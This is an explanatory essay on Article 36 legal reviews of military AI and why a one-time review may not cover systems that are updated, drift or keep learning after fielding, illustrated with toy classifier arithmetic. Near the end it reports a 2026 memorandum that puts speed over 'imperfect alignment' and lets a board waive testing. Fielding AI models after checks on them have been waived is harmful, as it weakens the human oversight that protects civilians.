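# Point-in-time legal reviews of military AI that changes after fielding

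## What a legal review of a weapon decides

A legal review is a state's formal determination of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Governments conduct their own reviews, often inside their defence ministries, before the weapon enters service. The chief legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Most of the weapons that states have reviewed, such as shells and rifles, change little after review. Weapons and targeting software built on artificial intelligence (AI) may change more, because engineers retrain them and some can keep learning by themselves. Whether an old review still holds for a changed system depends heavily on what the review decided.

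The idea is older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced certain exploding bullets, the signatories reserved the right to revisit the matter as science improved their weapons. A century later, when governments prepared the Protocol, some of them proposed an international body to judge new weapons. Too few others agreed, so Article 36 left each state to judge its own, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war research centre at West Point, the US military academy. That compromise explains much of how reviews work today, including why outsiders know so little about them.

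### The duty and its four stages

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Two allies can therefore review the same missile and properly reach different answers.

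In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), the legal scholar Russell Buchan interprets the duty to review a weapon as beginning as soon as a state studies it, or pays a company or university to do so, though a review at that point can be light. Development calls for a closer review. A state that acquires a weapon from abroad must review it afresh and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's review. The last review comes at adoption, when the weapon enters service, and may be fairly quick if the earlier reviews went well. Surveillance software that a government first develops for its police comes under the duty once someone decides on a military use for it.

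At every stage, the reviewer judges the weapon's normal or expected use. The phrase comes from the 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, the ICRC's handbook for governments, explains that the review is limited in this way because soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, so a duty to foresee all misuse would have no end. But the limit also ties the result to a stated use. Lawand points out that the same weapon may pass for one use and fail for another.

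### The order of a review

Article 36 prescribes no method, but Lawand and Buchan describe much the same sequence in practice. The first step is to decide whether the duty to review applies. A weapon is, roughly, an instrument for attacking people or objects, and most states include the whole weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, count a targeting sensor as part of the missile system that depends on it. Lawyers now commonly use the wider term "means" of warfare for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. "Methods" are the general ways of using weapons and means, such as sending drones in swarms. The item must also be new, and there is a separate dispute over how far a modification makes an old weapon new again.

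If the duty applies, the reviewer checks whether any rule bans that specific kind of weapon. Treaties and customary law (unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law) ban poison, biological and chemical weapons, and lasers designed to blind, among others. Some bans, such as the one on anti-personnel mines, bind only the states that have joined the treaty.

Few AI systems will fail at this point, since no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as a class. The reviewer then turns to the general rules that cover every weapon. The weapon must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. States must not use it if they can expect widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. An attacker must also be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that fails this test is indiscriminate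 by nature. For cases that no rule covers, Lawand adds the Martens clause, which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan doubts that the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful and treats it as an aid to interpreting the other rules.

The US Army's version is shorter. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the Army's top lawyer, lists three questions: whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Army reviewers also note whether the weapon needs particular training or rules of engagement.

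Because the treaty speaks of "some or all" circumstances, a review can do more than approve or reject a weapon. The ICRC's October 2016 post *Legal review of new weapons* quotes a Belgian defence lawyer who names three possible results: prohibited, lawful, or lawful with certain restrictions. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide blast, which may be lawful in open country but very hard to use lawfully against a target in a crowded town. The reviewer should then attach conditions to the approval, and the armed forces should write them into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives an AI example, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. In tests, it might distinguish combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but do far worse when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The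 approval should then come with a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it performed well.

Such an approval applies to a particular machine doing a particular job in particular surroundings. People can easily forget this once they start repeating only that "it passed legal review."

### Why targeting law enters the review

Three rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as striking at a different hour or using a smaller bomb.

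These rules depend on the facts of the moment, and commanders normally apply them in the field. A reviewer of rifles can mostly leave them aside, because the person holding the rifle has to tell a soldier from a farmer. The review need only establish that the bullet goes roughly where the shooter aims and does not injure in a forbidden way. An autonomous weapon system, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines it, selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a general target profile. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. How well the system tells a tank from a tractor is therefore a property of the weapon, and a reviewer has to examine it.

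Goussac and Liivoja describe the shift similarly. They say reviews used to centre on weapons bans and arms-control treaties, and that military AI brings in the rules on attacks and other bodies of law, such as human rights law. Lawand had already allowed for this in 2006, saying that the targeting rules matter to a review to the extent that the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects show whether soldiers could use it lawfully.

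The machine is not responsible for obeying the law. The ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. The reviewer has to establish whether a commander, who still has legal duties at the time of the attack, could foresee the system's behaviour well enough to make those judgements. In the ICRC's view, this requires the system to be understandable, predictable and explainable. Modern AI struggles to meet that standard because its developers often cannot explain why it produced a given output. Buchan warns that a good test record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if there is no technical explanation for it.

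### Who must review, and how many states do

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, which numbered 174 in 2016, according to the ICRC. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both conduct reviews. The American procedure dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol, and rests on the Department of Defense's own policy. The US government has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel has called reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them a duty for non-parties.

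Customary law might require weapon reviews even from states outside the treaty. Lawand argues that the duty is almost a matter of logic, since a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out which ones are unlawful. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also hold that the duty is arguably customary. Buchan is more cautious. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, so there is little practice outside it to show that states feel bound independently, and practice within it is poor as well. He finds a narrower duty in the customary obligation to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. This duty would require a review before fielding (the moment a capability enters service), but only against the laws of war, and not during earlier study and development. The evidence does not seem to support a much broader duty. In practice, the United States government could rewrite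 its review rules without breaking any treaty.

Few states review weapons, and the estimates of how many do are rather old. In the 2016 ICRC post, Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, put the number at between 15 and 20 and said that many others relied on manufacturers' information and on other states' reviews. His examples include the United States, which is not among the 174 parties, so the figure is not strictly a share of them. Buchan's 2026 article still gives "fewer than 20", which dates from July 2019. The most recent dated estimate appears to be Meier's figure of around 20, from December 2022. Fewer still have described their procedures in any detail. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), compiled from questionnaires by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Belgium,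 the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway.

These figures include only states known to conduct reviews, and others may do so without disclosing it. Even so, most parties to the Protocol probably do not conduct the reviews it requires.

### Legal advice, usually secret

A committee or a single official may carry out the review. In both cases, lawyers depend on engineers, doctors and weapons testers to tell them what the weapon is, how accurately and reliably it performs, and what it does to bodies and the environment. With AI, the company that built the system holds much of this information, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can hinder sharing it.

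A legal review of a weapon produces, in effect, legal advice. Goussac and Liivoja describe it as one input to the decision about whether to develop or buy the weapon, alongside technical, operational, strategic, policy and ethical advice. If the lawyers find the weapon's normal use unlawful, that should override any advice in favour. If they find it lawful, the decision-maker can go on considering the weapon but may still refuse it on other grounds, since a favourable review is little guide to whether buying it is wise.

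States usually classify their reviews or otherwise keep them confidential, so the public rarely sees the results. Buchan accepts the security reasons for this as legitimate, but notes that the secrecy feeds doubts about how rigorous the reviews are. The ICRC asks states to share how they conduct reviews, but does not insist that they share the outcomes. The UK government (2016) describes reviews as the means by which commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies "can be assured that UK weapons are lawful", but members of the public usually have to trust the procedure without seeing its results.

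### Whether decision-support systems need a review

Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision-support system informs a human decision, for example by proposing targets, and leaves the use of force to people. It is unsettled whether such software needs a legal review, and different armies answer the question differently.

Meier illustrates the American position with Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army demonstration in which three systems worked in sequence. TITAN, a ground station, was to turn data from satellites and other sources into targeting data. Prometheus used an algorithm to help find targets in that data. FIRESTORM matched each target to the available weapons and sent the options to a commander. The time from sensor data to choice of weapon fell from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. By the next year, an improved FIRESTORM could offer 21 firing solutions for a target, up from six.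 US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. None of the three systems counts as a weapon, because the commander still chose whether to attack, so none would be reviewed. Meier wonders whether the policy should be widened to cover such tools, but suspects that this might be too burdensome.

Parties to the Protocol must also review any new "means or method" of warfare, and Buchan thinks this wording covers targeting software. His examples are two Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Although analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decisions, Buchan classes both systems as means of warfare because they inform the choice of targets and so directly affect the ability to attack. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would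 not count as a means of warfare.

Buchan's reading fits the treaty's text better, at least for the states the treaty binds. A tool that nominates targets affects what gets attacked even if a human gives the final approval. Deciding where to draw the line is harder, since intelligence and logistics software also affects attacks indirectly. Goussac and Liivoja would rather not rely on the definition. They favour an approach by Damian Copeland, a specialist in these reviews, in which the reviewer looks at what the software does, asks whether international law regulates that function and, if it does, checks that the function can comply.

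A review also would not necessarily have caught what critics object to in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. They see the problem mainly in how the military used the systems, particularly in how many targets the systems generated and how quickly.

### What a trained model is, and when it changes

Most current military AI rests on machine learning, and a toy example is enough to show what that means. Suppose a program has to recognise tanks from two sensor readings, length in metres and engine heat on a scale from 0 to 10. It computes

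$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{heat} - 8$$

and reports a tank whenever the score is above zero. A tank 7 metres long with a heat of 6 scores 1.5, so the program reports it. A bus 12 metres long with a heat of 1.5 scores −0.5, and the program passes over it. The formula is the model. The numbers 0.5, 1 and 8 are its parameters, and they fix how it behaves. A real image-recognition model works on the same principle with millions of parameters or more, which is why nobody can read its behaviour off the numbers.

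A computer sets the model's parameters during training. It starts from roughly arbitrary values, runs the model on examples for which people have already supplied the right answers, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. Before the system is fielded, engineers test the finished model on examples it did not see in training and count its mistakes. Those counts are a large part of the evidence available to a reviewer of an AI system.

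If the parameters then stay fixed, the model is frozen. The 8 remains an 8 until engineers decide to train the model again (retraining) and install the new version as an update, so they know when it changed. With in-service learning, the system keeps adjusting its own parameters using the data it receives after fielding. Suppose a few weeks of operations change the 8 to a 7. The bus now scores 0.5, and the program reports a tank. No one decided to make this change, and people may not notice it until the system is next tested or makes the mistake during operations.

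Writers on military law sometimes conflate the two cases. Assaad and Dorsey, for instance, call machine-learning models "inherently dynamic", but a frozen model changes only if engineers change it. Learning is also separate from autonomy. The ICRC counts an ordinary landmine, which does not learn, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, while a decision-support system with no weapon attached may learn every day. Freezing a model also does not guarantee consistent results. The formula above will always treat the same readings the same way, but an enemy who finds a way to cool his engines will change the readings.

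## The assumption that one review covers the whole operational life

A point-in-time review is a legal review whose evidence and conclusion concern a capability as it stood on one date. Every review is like this to some degree, because engineers can only test the version in front of them. The armed forces then rely on the result for the capability's operational life, from fielding to withdrawal from service, which can last decades. To get from a finding about one date to a permission that lasts that long, somebody has to assume quite a lot. As an argument, the assumption runs as follows:

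1. On the date of the review, the armed forces could lawfully use the reviewed version in its expected use.
2. The items they field keep the same legally relevant behaviour.
3. The use and the surroundings stay as the review described them.
4. The state's legal obligations stay the same.
5. The evidence was good enough that later knowledge will not overturn the finding.

Therefore, the approval holds until the armed forces withdraw the capability.

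The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, so any doubt must be about whether the premises are true of a particular weapon. The premise about evidence is needed because a reviewer cannot observe lawfulness directly. She infers it from test results and technical explanations, and a reasonable inference can turn out to be wrong. Later evidence can show that error, although it cannot change whether soldiers could lawfully use the weapon on the review date.

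### Why the assumption works for a rifle round

Suppose an army adopts a new rifle cartridge. Its accuracy and the wounds it causes depend on the bullet's weight, shape, construction and speed, which the factory controls. A round made on the same production line ten years later will do almost the same thing. Propellant may become less reliable with age, but armies have their own reasons to throw out bad ammunition.

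The surroundings hardly matter when reviewing ammunition, because the soldier picks the targets whether in a city or a desert. The evidence is also very strong, since the physics is well understood and the reviewer can learn a great deal about a batch by testing a sample. The law could change, but a government would know if it had joined a treaty banning ammunition it uses.

It is therefore sensible to review a rifle round only once. Repeating the review every year would only take lawyers away from weapons that need their attention. But this policy is sensible because of facts about bullets, and it suits other weapons only to the extent that those facts are also true of them.

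### How acquisition practice built it in

Defence ministries generally made legal reviews part of weapons procurement. The four stages in Article 36 all come before or at entry into service, and Lawand's ICRC handbook treats timing largely as a question of which procurement stages should include a review. National rules are similar. Germany's defence procurement agency commissioned a manual, published in 2000, on testing compliance with international law "at the initial point of procurement". Sweden's 1994 ordinance covers the review of "arms projects". For the United States, Lawand's list of documents establishing reviews includes the Pentagon's directive on its acquisition system.

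There were good practical reasons to review weapons before fielding. A ministry can still redesign or cancel a weapon before it has paid for thousands of them, and a procurement project has fixed dates for sign-off. But this arrangement made the review a procurement step to be completed before the weapon reached the troops. The United Kingdom reviews weapons at several procurement milestones, and some legal writers want a review at every key decision. These extra reviews may catch more mistakes, but they all take place before fielding.

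A single legal review before delivery suits goods. A ministry writes a specification, a company builds the product, testers check it, and the ministry accepts delivery. The company's work is then mostly finished apart from repairs and spare parts, and the ministry owns more or less what its lawyers reviewed. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja argue that buying some military AI is closer to buying a service. AI companies develop their products in repeated rounds, and the technology needs changes over time to stay safe and effective. The ministry is paying for something like continued performance, which the supplier provides by sending new versions. No delivery is obviously the last, so it is hard to say which one the legal review should precede. Governments are also under pressure to buy and field AI faster, which leaves less time to fit reviews into a process that no longer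 has a fixed order.

The contrast between goods and services is a matter of degree. Armies have long upgraded tanks and aircraft, and Goussac and Liivoja acknowledge that armies have used software for decades without much concern about its legality. But new versions now arrive more often and can have a greater effect on the choice of targets.

### A default that few people state outright

Hardly anyone defends the assumption in its full form. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Asser Institute research paper, Kwik (2025) writes that people often see a legal review as a "discrete, one-time requirement", usually just before adoption. He suspects that most reviews of military AI follow this pattern. However, he infers this from how few states conduct reviews at all, and he has no set of actual AI reviews, which would be hard to assemble. SIPRI (2020)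 reported in *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* that 11 of the 27 EU members appeared to have a formal review process and that only five had published detailed information about it.

The public rules mostly contradict the idea that one review covers a system's whole operational life. The UK government promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a page in its online casebook, lists weapons modified after passing a review among those that need reviewing. Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes "new" again after a material change. As early as 1999, an international Red Cross conference encouraged states to check weapons they already held as well as those they were buying. Careful lawyers also limit the scope of the original finding. Kwik quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 work by a group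 of experts on international law and cyber operations, which ties legality to the expected use "at the time the evaluation is conducted".

A fairer version of the assumption is that an approval lasts by default until somebody reports a change. Criticism of "one review for life" is partly aimed at a position that nobody holds.

Buchan comes close to defending this default. He rejects calls from some states and scholars for continuous review of AI weapons throughout their service, arguing that only a material change makes a weapon new. His position has considerable merit. Many changes to equipment have no legal importance, and specialist reviewers are probably scarce. A lawyer who has to review everything again is also likely to be less careful each time.

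Still, the default works only under three conditions. The change has to be discrete, so that someone can compare the new version with the reviewed baseline (the version, intended use and operating conditions that the legal review examined). A person has to make the change, because a ministry can order people to report what they have done. And the news has to reach the reviewer, who may work in a different organisation from the engineers and never see a contractor's release notes. If any of these conditions fails, the reviewer can't treat the lack of a report as evidence that nothing has changed, but the approval stays in force anyway.

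### A missile with a software update

A guided missile might pass its legal review and, five years later, receive an update from the manufacturer for its seeker, the sensor and software that find the target. The missile may then no longer behave as it did in the review. But people are in a good position to find out, because engineers wrote the update, it has a version number, and technicians will install it on a known date.

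Whether an update needs a new review depends on whether the change is material, and Buchan gives an example of each kind. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. By the same reasoning, correcting the missile's battery display is immaterial, while changing how the seeker chooses between two ships is material.

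Many updates will fall in between. Code that filters out reflections from waves might also affect how the seeker treats a small fishing boat. The engineer who wrote it may think of it as a bug fix and never mention it to a lawyer. If so, the default has failed, because the engineer made a legal judgement without noticing.

Commanders may also find a new use for a weapon that has not itself changed. Buchan describes an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer should approve only for use against structures, or vehicles with nobody nearby. If a unit later uses it against infantry, the approval does not cover that use, even though no component has changed. The change is still discrete and made by a person, but the person who should report it is now a commander, who is probably busy.

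Frequent updates make it harder to rely on a single review. SIPRI warns that software is so easy to modify that states could end up constantly assessing and reassessing it. If a review takes two months, lawyers can keep up with one update a year. But if updates come every fortnight, about four more will arrive before they finish reviewing the first. The air force must then either hold updates back, including some that might protect civilians, or field versions that lawyers haven't reviewed.

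### A frozen image classifier

Freezing the model seems to make it like a rifle round, which stays the same after its legal review. Suppose a drone carries a frozen image classifier, a program that labels what its camera sees as military or civilian, and nobody updates it.

Unlike a bullet, the classifier has to recognise things, and its accuracy depends on what passes in front of the camera. That can change while the software stays the same. Snow falls, the enemy repaints its trucks, or the army sends the drone to a country where farmers' vehicles resemble military ones. A fall in accuracy for such reasons is a form of drift, meaning a change in performance that comes from the environment or the adversary and not from the model. It breaks the premise about use and surroundings, even though the unchanged version number makes the premise about behaviour look safe.

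The default works for some of these changes. Whoever decided to send the drone abroad, for example, could have told the reviewer. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons covers changes in algorithms, operating environments and expected enemy countermeasures. But enemies do not announce their countermeasures, and if they gradually change how they paint their trucks, the reviewer has no specific date on which to act.

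Kwik has a harder case, in which neither the system nor its surroundings change. In his invented example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern in the region's traditional clothing when seen from one particular angle. The testers had included typical local dress, but not that angle. The flaw was present throughout the review, but people discovered it only later. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation" and says most rules on re-review would not cover it because they are triggered by modifications. Belgium's rules come closer to covering it, since they require a new evaluation when relevant information becomes available after the review commission has dealt with a weapon, although Kwik mentions them in connection with reviews during development.

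Hidden flaws of this kind exist. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers classified the result as an elephant, while people could still recognise the cat by its outline. The classifiers apparently relied more on texture than on shape. A reviewer who saw only a good score on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect this. More testing would reduce such surprises, but nobody can test every image that a war might produce.

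Kwik compares failures in military AI to the occasional failures of other weapons, noting that a state would not ordinarily reconsider the legality of a rocket because sudden freezing or turbulence made it malfunction in an unprecedented way. I would put less weight on this comparison if the failure lies in a classifier.

The drone's flaw is in every copy of the software, so the same error will occur whenever someone in that clothing stands at that angle, whereas the weather affects one rocket and may never recur in that form.

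In Kwik's example, several platoons had similar incidents, and each commander could easily have dismissed his own as a fluke. A default of waiting for somebody to report a problem fails here because each person saw too little to know there was anything to report. Later knowledge need not invalidate the whole approval, though. Kwik thinks it unlikely that a second review would find the drones impossible to use lawfully. The reviewer might instead bar them from regions where people commonly wear such clothing.

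### A system that keeps learning

In-service learning removes almost everything that made the missile update manageable. The system changes itself, perhaps slightly and continuously, and a reviewer cannot see the changes unless someone has built a way to measure them.

In the 2020 report, Vincent Boulanin, Netta Goussac and their co-authors at SIPRI describe the challenge as ensuring that the review of such a system does not become "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". They present this as a problem for states to solve, not as a finding that reviews of learning systems expire on the first day, and they credit the point to a 2019 article by Goussac. The passage concerns only systems that change how they function after activation. Kwik's paraphrase also includes models that receive frequent updates, which seems a stretch because such a model does not change between updates.

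Kwik replies that the concern is often overstated, because a change to individual weights (a model's parameters) does not fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves. The toy tank detector, which reports a tank when the score is above zero, gave a bus a score of −0.5. If a day of learning changed the 8 in its formula to 7.9, the bus would score −0.4 and the program would still not report a tank, so a change this small would not invalidate the review.

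Now suppose that the same thing happens every day. After $n$ days the bus scores

$$0.5 \times 12 + 1.5 - (8 - 0.1n) = 0.1n - 0.5$$

On the fifth day, the score is exactly zero and the bus is still safe. On the sixth, the score is 0.1 and the program reports a tank, although the sixth adjustment was no larger than the other five. Kwik's reply is right about each adjustment but does not address their combined effect. Real learning algorithms also commonly adjust many weights at once, so a reply about individual weights is of limited use. Kwik himself says that the underlying worry "remains valid", and he cites gradual shifts in weights as one reason it is unclear when a new review is due.

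Much of the disagreement is about what "invalid" means. If it means only that the fielded system differs from the reviewed one, the claim is true after the first adjustment but trivial, since even a scratch makes a rifle differ from the one reviewed. If it means that the armed forces can no longer use the system lawfully, the claim will usually be false on the first day. The more useful meaning is that the evidence no longer supports the review's conclusion. That could happen at first use, even while the system performs perfectly, if the reviewer tested only the starting version and did not know how much learning could change it. It need not happen if she had good reasons to believe that the learning would stay within limits she had examined.

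Buchan's rule that only a material change calls for a new review may well be correct as law, but it does not solve this problem, because somebody has to keep measuring the system to know when many immaterial changes have added up to a material one. The default does not require that measurement. It relies on people to report the changes they make, and these changes happen without anyone making them.

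### When the law changes

Even a weapon as simple as a rifle round can become unlawful in storage if the law changes. For example, a state might have approved an anti-personnel mine in the 1980s and then joined the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The earlier approval would no longer have been valid, even though the mine had not changed.

The ICRC casebook lists existing weapons for review if the state has joined a new treaty that may affect their legality. Buchan goes further, saying that a new review must take place when a state's international obligations change. He does not explain how an unchanged weapon becomes "new", the word in Article 36 that triggers the duty to review. Taken literally, his rule would require a review even when the changed obligations have nothing to do with the weapon. He presumably means only obligations that bear on the weapon, but the ICRC's narrower wording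 is easier to apply.

Repeating a legal review matters more when a new rule leaves room for judgement than when it bans a weapon outright, because a ban binds the state whether or not a lawyer reviews the weapon again. States are considering a treaty on autonomous weapons. If they agreed to require some degree of human control, somebody would have to work out which systems already in service complied.

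A new treaty suits the default fairly well, since people make it on a known date and government lawyers are likely to hear about it first. Customary law fits less well. Buchan expects the development of AI to affect both customary law and the way states interpret their existing treaties, and such changes can build up over years without a formal act to mark them. A reviewer could miss them much as she could miss a slow change in a model's parameters.

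Some governments review weapons against the law they expect in future as well as current law. Buchan cites the British military manual of 2004 as an example. He regards this as a matter of policy, or perhaps national law, rather than a requirement of Article 36. He thinks the motive is almost certainly to save money, because a ministry does not want to spend years developing a weapon that a treaty is about to ban.

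## How a fielded AI capability comes to differ from the one reviewed

A capability in service can stop matching its legal review in five ways:

- In-service learning: the system changes its own parameters.
- Retraining or replacement: engineers, usually the supplier's, install a retrained or different model as an update.
- Drift: performance changes because the surroundings or the enemy do.
- Change of use: the armed forces give the system a new task, place or group of users.
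- New knowledge: the system and its use stay the same, but people find out something the reviewer did not know.

Learning and updates undermine the assumption that the fielded item behaves like the reviewed one. Drift and changes of use undermine the assumptions about use and surroundings, and new knowledge undermines the evidence. Several of these changes can affect one weapon at once, but it is useful to distinguish them because they leave different traces. An update has a version number and a new use usually follows an order, while drift leaves no trace in the software.

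### How a system learns in service

Suppose an armed ground vehicle carries a camera and a classifier that keeps learning. For each object, the classifier adds up contributions from features such as shape, size and heat, then adds a fixed number called the bias. The logistic function turns the total $s$ into an output between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The vehicle reports a target when the output is above 0.5, which corresponds to a total above zero. For a borderline object, such as a farm truck with a long pipe on its roof, the features contribute 3.5 and the bias is −4.0. The total is −0.5 and the output is 0.38, so the vehicle does not report the truck as a target.

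Learning then takes four steps. First, the vehicle records new data, such as readings from an object that received an output of 0.75. Second, someone confirms that the object was a tank, which gives an error signal of 0.25 because the correct output was 1. Third, the software updates the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error, here by raising the bias. The increase is the error times a small number called the learning rate, so a rate of 0.2 raises the bias by 0.05. Fourth, the new bias shifts the decision boundary for every object the vehicle judges afterward.

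Twenty such updates raise the bias from −4.0 to −3.0. The truck's total is now 0.5 and its output is 0.62, so the vehicle reports a target, as it has since the eleventh update. Real updates would usually change the weights on the features as well as the bias, and would shrink as the outputs approached the right answers.

None of the twenty updates came from a farm truck. The vehicle used to report an object only if the object's features contributed more than 4.0. That threshold is now 3.0, so the vehicle also reports objects that score between the two. An engineer who checked the updates against the tanks that produced them would see only an improvement, because the vehicle now recognises tanks with more confidence.

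The new boundary may be right for the place where the vehicle learned it. Hot desert ground can mask engine heat, so real tanks there might contribute only 3.5, and the lower boundary would catch them. But when the vehicle returns to cooler farmland, it keeps the desert boundary and reports trucks that it used to ignore. Engineers call the severe form of this problem catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a model needed for its earlier work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk when engineers do the tuning. Repeatedly adjusting a system to one narrow deployment may make it worse in environments that its original training covered but where nobody field-tested it.

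### Where the error signal comes from

During training, people supply the right answers. In combat there may be nobody to do so, and a learning system needs some substitute.

Some versions of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled data during use, substitute the model's best guess for the correct answer. The truck with an output of 0.62 would then count as a confirmed target with an error of +0.38, and the next update would push its output higher. If the output had been 0.38, the update would have pushed it lower. In both cases the model becomes more confident, even if its guess was wrong.

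Strike records are another possible substitute, but they cover only the objects that the system engaged. Suppose the vehicle engages 100 objects, each with an output of 0.9, and 90 of them really are military. If the records are accurate, they produce 90 errors of +0.1 and 10 errors of −0.9, which cancel out and leave the bias unchanged. If nobody inspects the sites and the records list every object struck as a target, all 100 errors are +0.1. They add up to +10, so the bias rises and the vehicle reports targets more readily.

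A log like this is plausible. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan on American post-strike assessments, which found that the data are often incomplete. He adds that such assessments rarely cover harm to civilians and mostly measure whether the strike achieved its military objective. Even accurate strike records would not cover objects the vehicle did not attack, so it could not learn from them that it had overlooked a tank.

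Vehicles in a fleet also diverge when each learns separately. Two may leave the factory with identical software, and a month later one has a bias of −3.0 and the other −4.3, because the second has worked among many civilian vehicles and careful people have corrected its false alarms. The same farm truck now gets a score of 0.62 from the first and 0.31 from the second. A reviewer who examined the vehicle before fielding has not examined either one in its current state, and testing one tells her little about the other. The army could keep the fleet uniform by pooling the data and sending every vehicle the same update, but bad records from one vehicle would then affect them all.

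### Whether fielded systems actually learn

Kwik thinks in-service learning may be invaluable against an adaptive enemy. He compares it to a spam filter, which has to keep adjusting because spammers change their methods. He also accepts that learning in service makes a system harder to predict.

It is much harder to find evidence that armed forces have fielded weapons that learn this way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented unmanned or AI-based capabilities, using information from 2019 to 2024. They class 14 as deployed, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, and Project Maven, an American system for command and targeting. They give each system's developer, country, purpose and status, but not whether its model changes itself after fielding. They call adaptivity a problem of modern military AI in general, but this does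 not show that any particular drone on the list learns in service.

There is more public information about updates than about in-service learning. American policy on military AI, for example, assumes that companies will deliver new models and that the armed forces will install them. Most fielded systems therefore seem likely not to change between updates, although this is an inference from how governments buy software, and a secret programme could easily be an exception. On present evidence, retraining and replacement probably account for more of the change in fielded models than in-service learning does.

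### How fast the model gets replaced

The clearest official statement on how quickly the US military should update its AI models comes from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also wants system designs that let the armed forces swap components at commercial speed.

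The memorandum covers military operations as well as office software. One of its priority projects would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. If a company released four models in a year, the 30-day rule would put four different models behind the same interface.

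In his memorandum, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The memorandum does not mention legal reviews of weapons, but the American review rests on department policy, so the board might in principle be able to waive it.

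Actual practice is much slower. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, compares the 30-day rule with the authorisation that software needs before it can run on a military network, which routinely takes three to six months in the Army, Navy and Air Force, the three services he studied. The Army may need another assessment when a capability moves from an office network to equipment in the field. Courtney expects the new board to deal with delays one at a time because it does not create a standing process for approving new models.

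The arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI, is a rough check on this. The department announced the partnership with OpenAI on 9 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected the launch in early July. The product went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. This was a new supplier's first product on the platform, so an update to a model already there could go faster. It was also for unclassified work such as planning and logistics, so it is weak evidence of how fast a targeting system would change.

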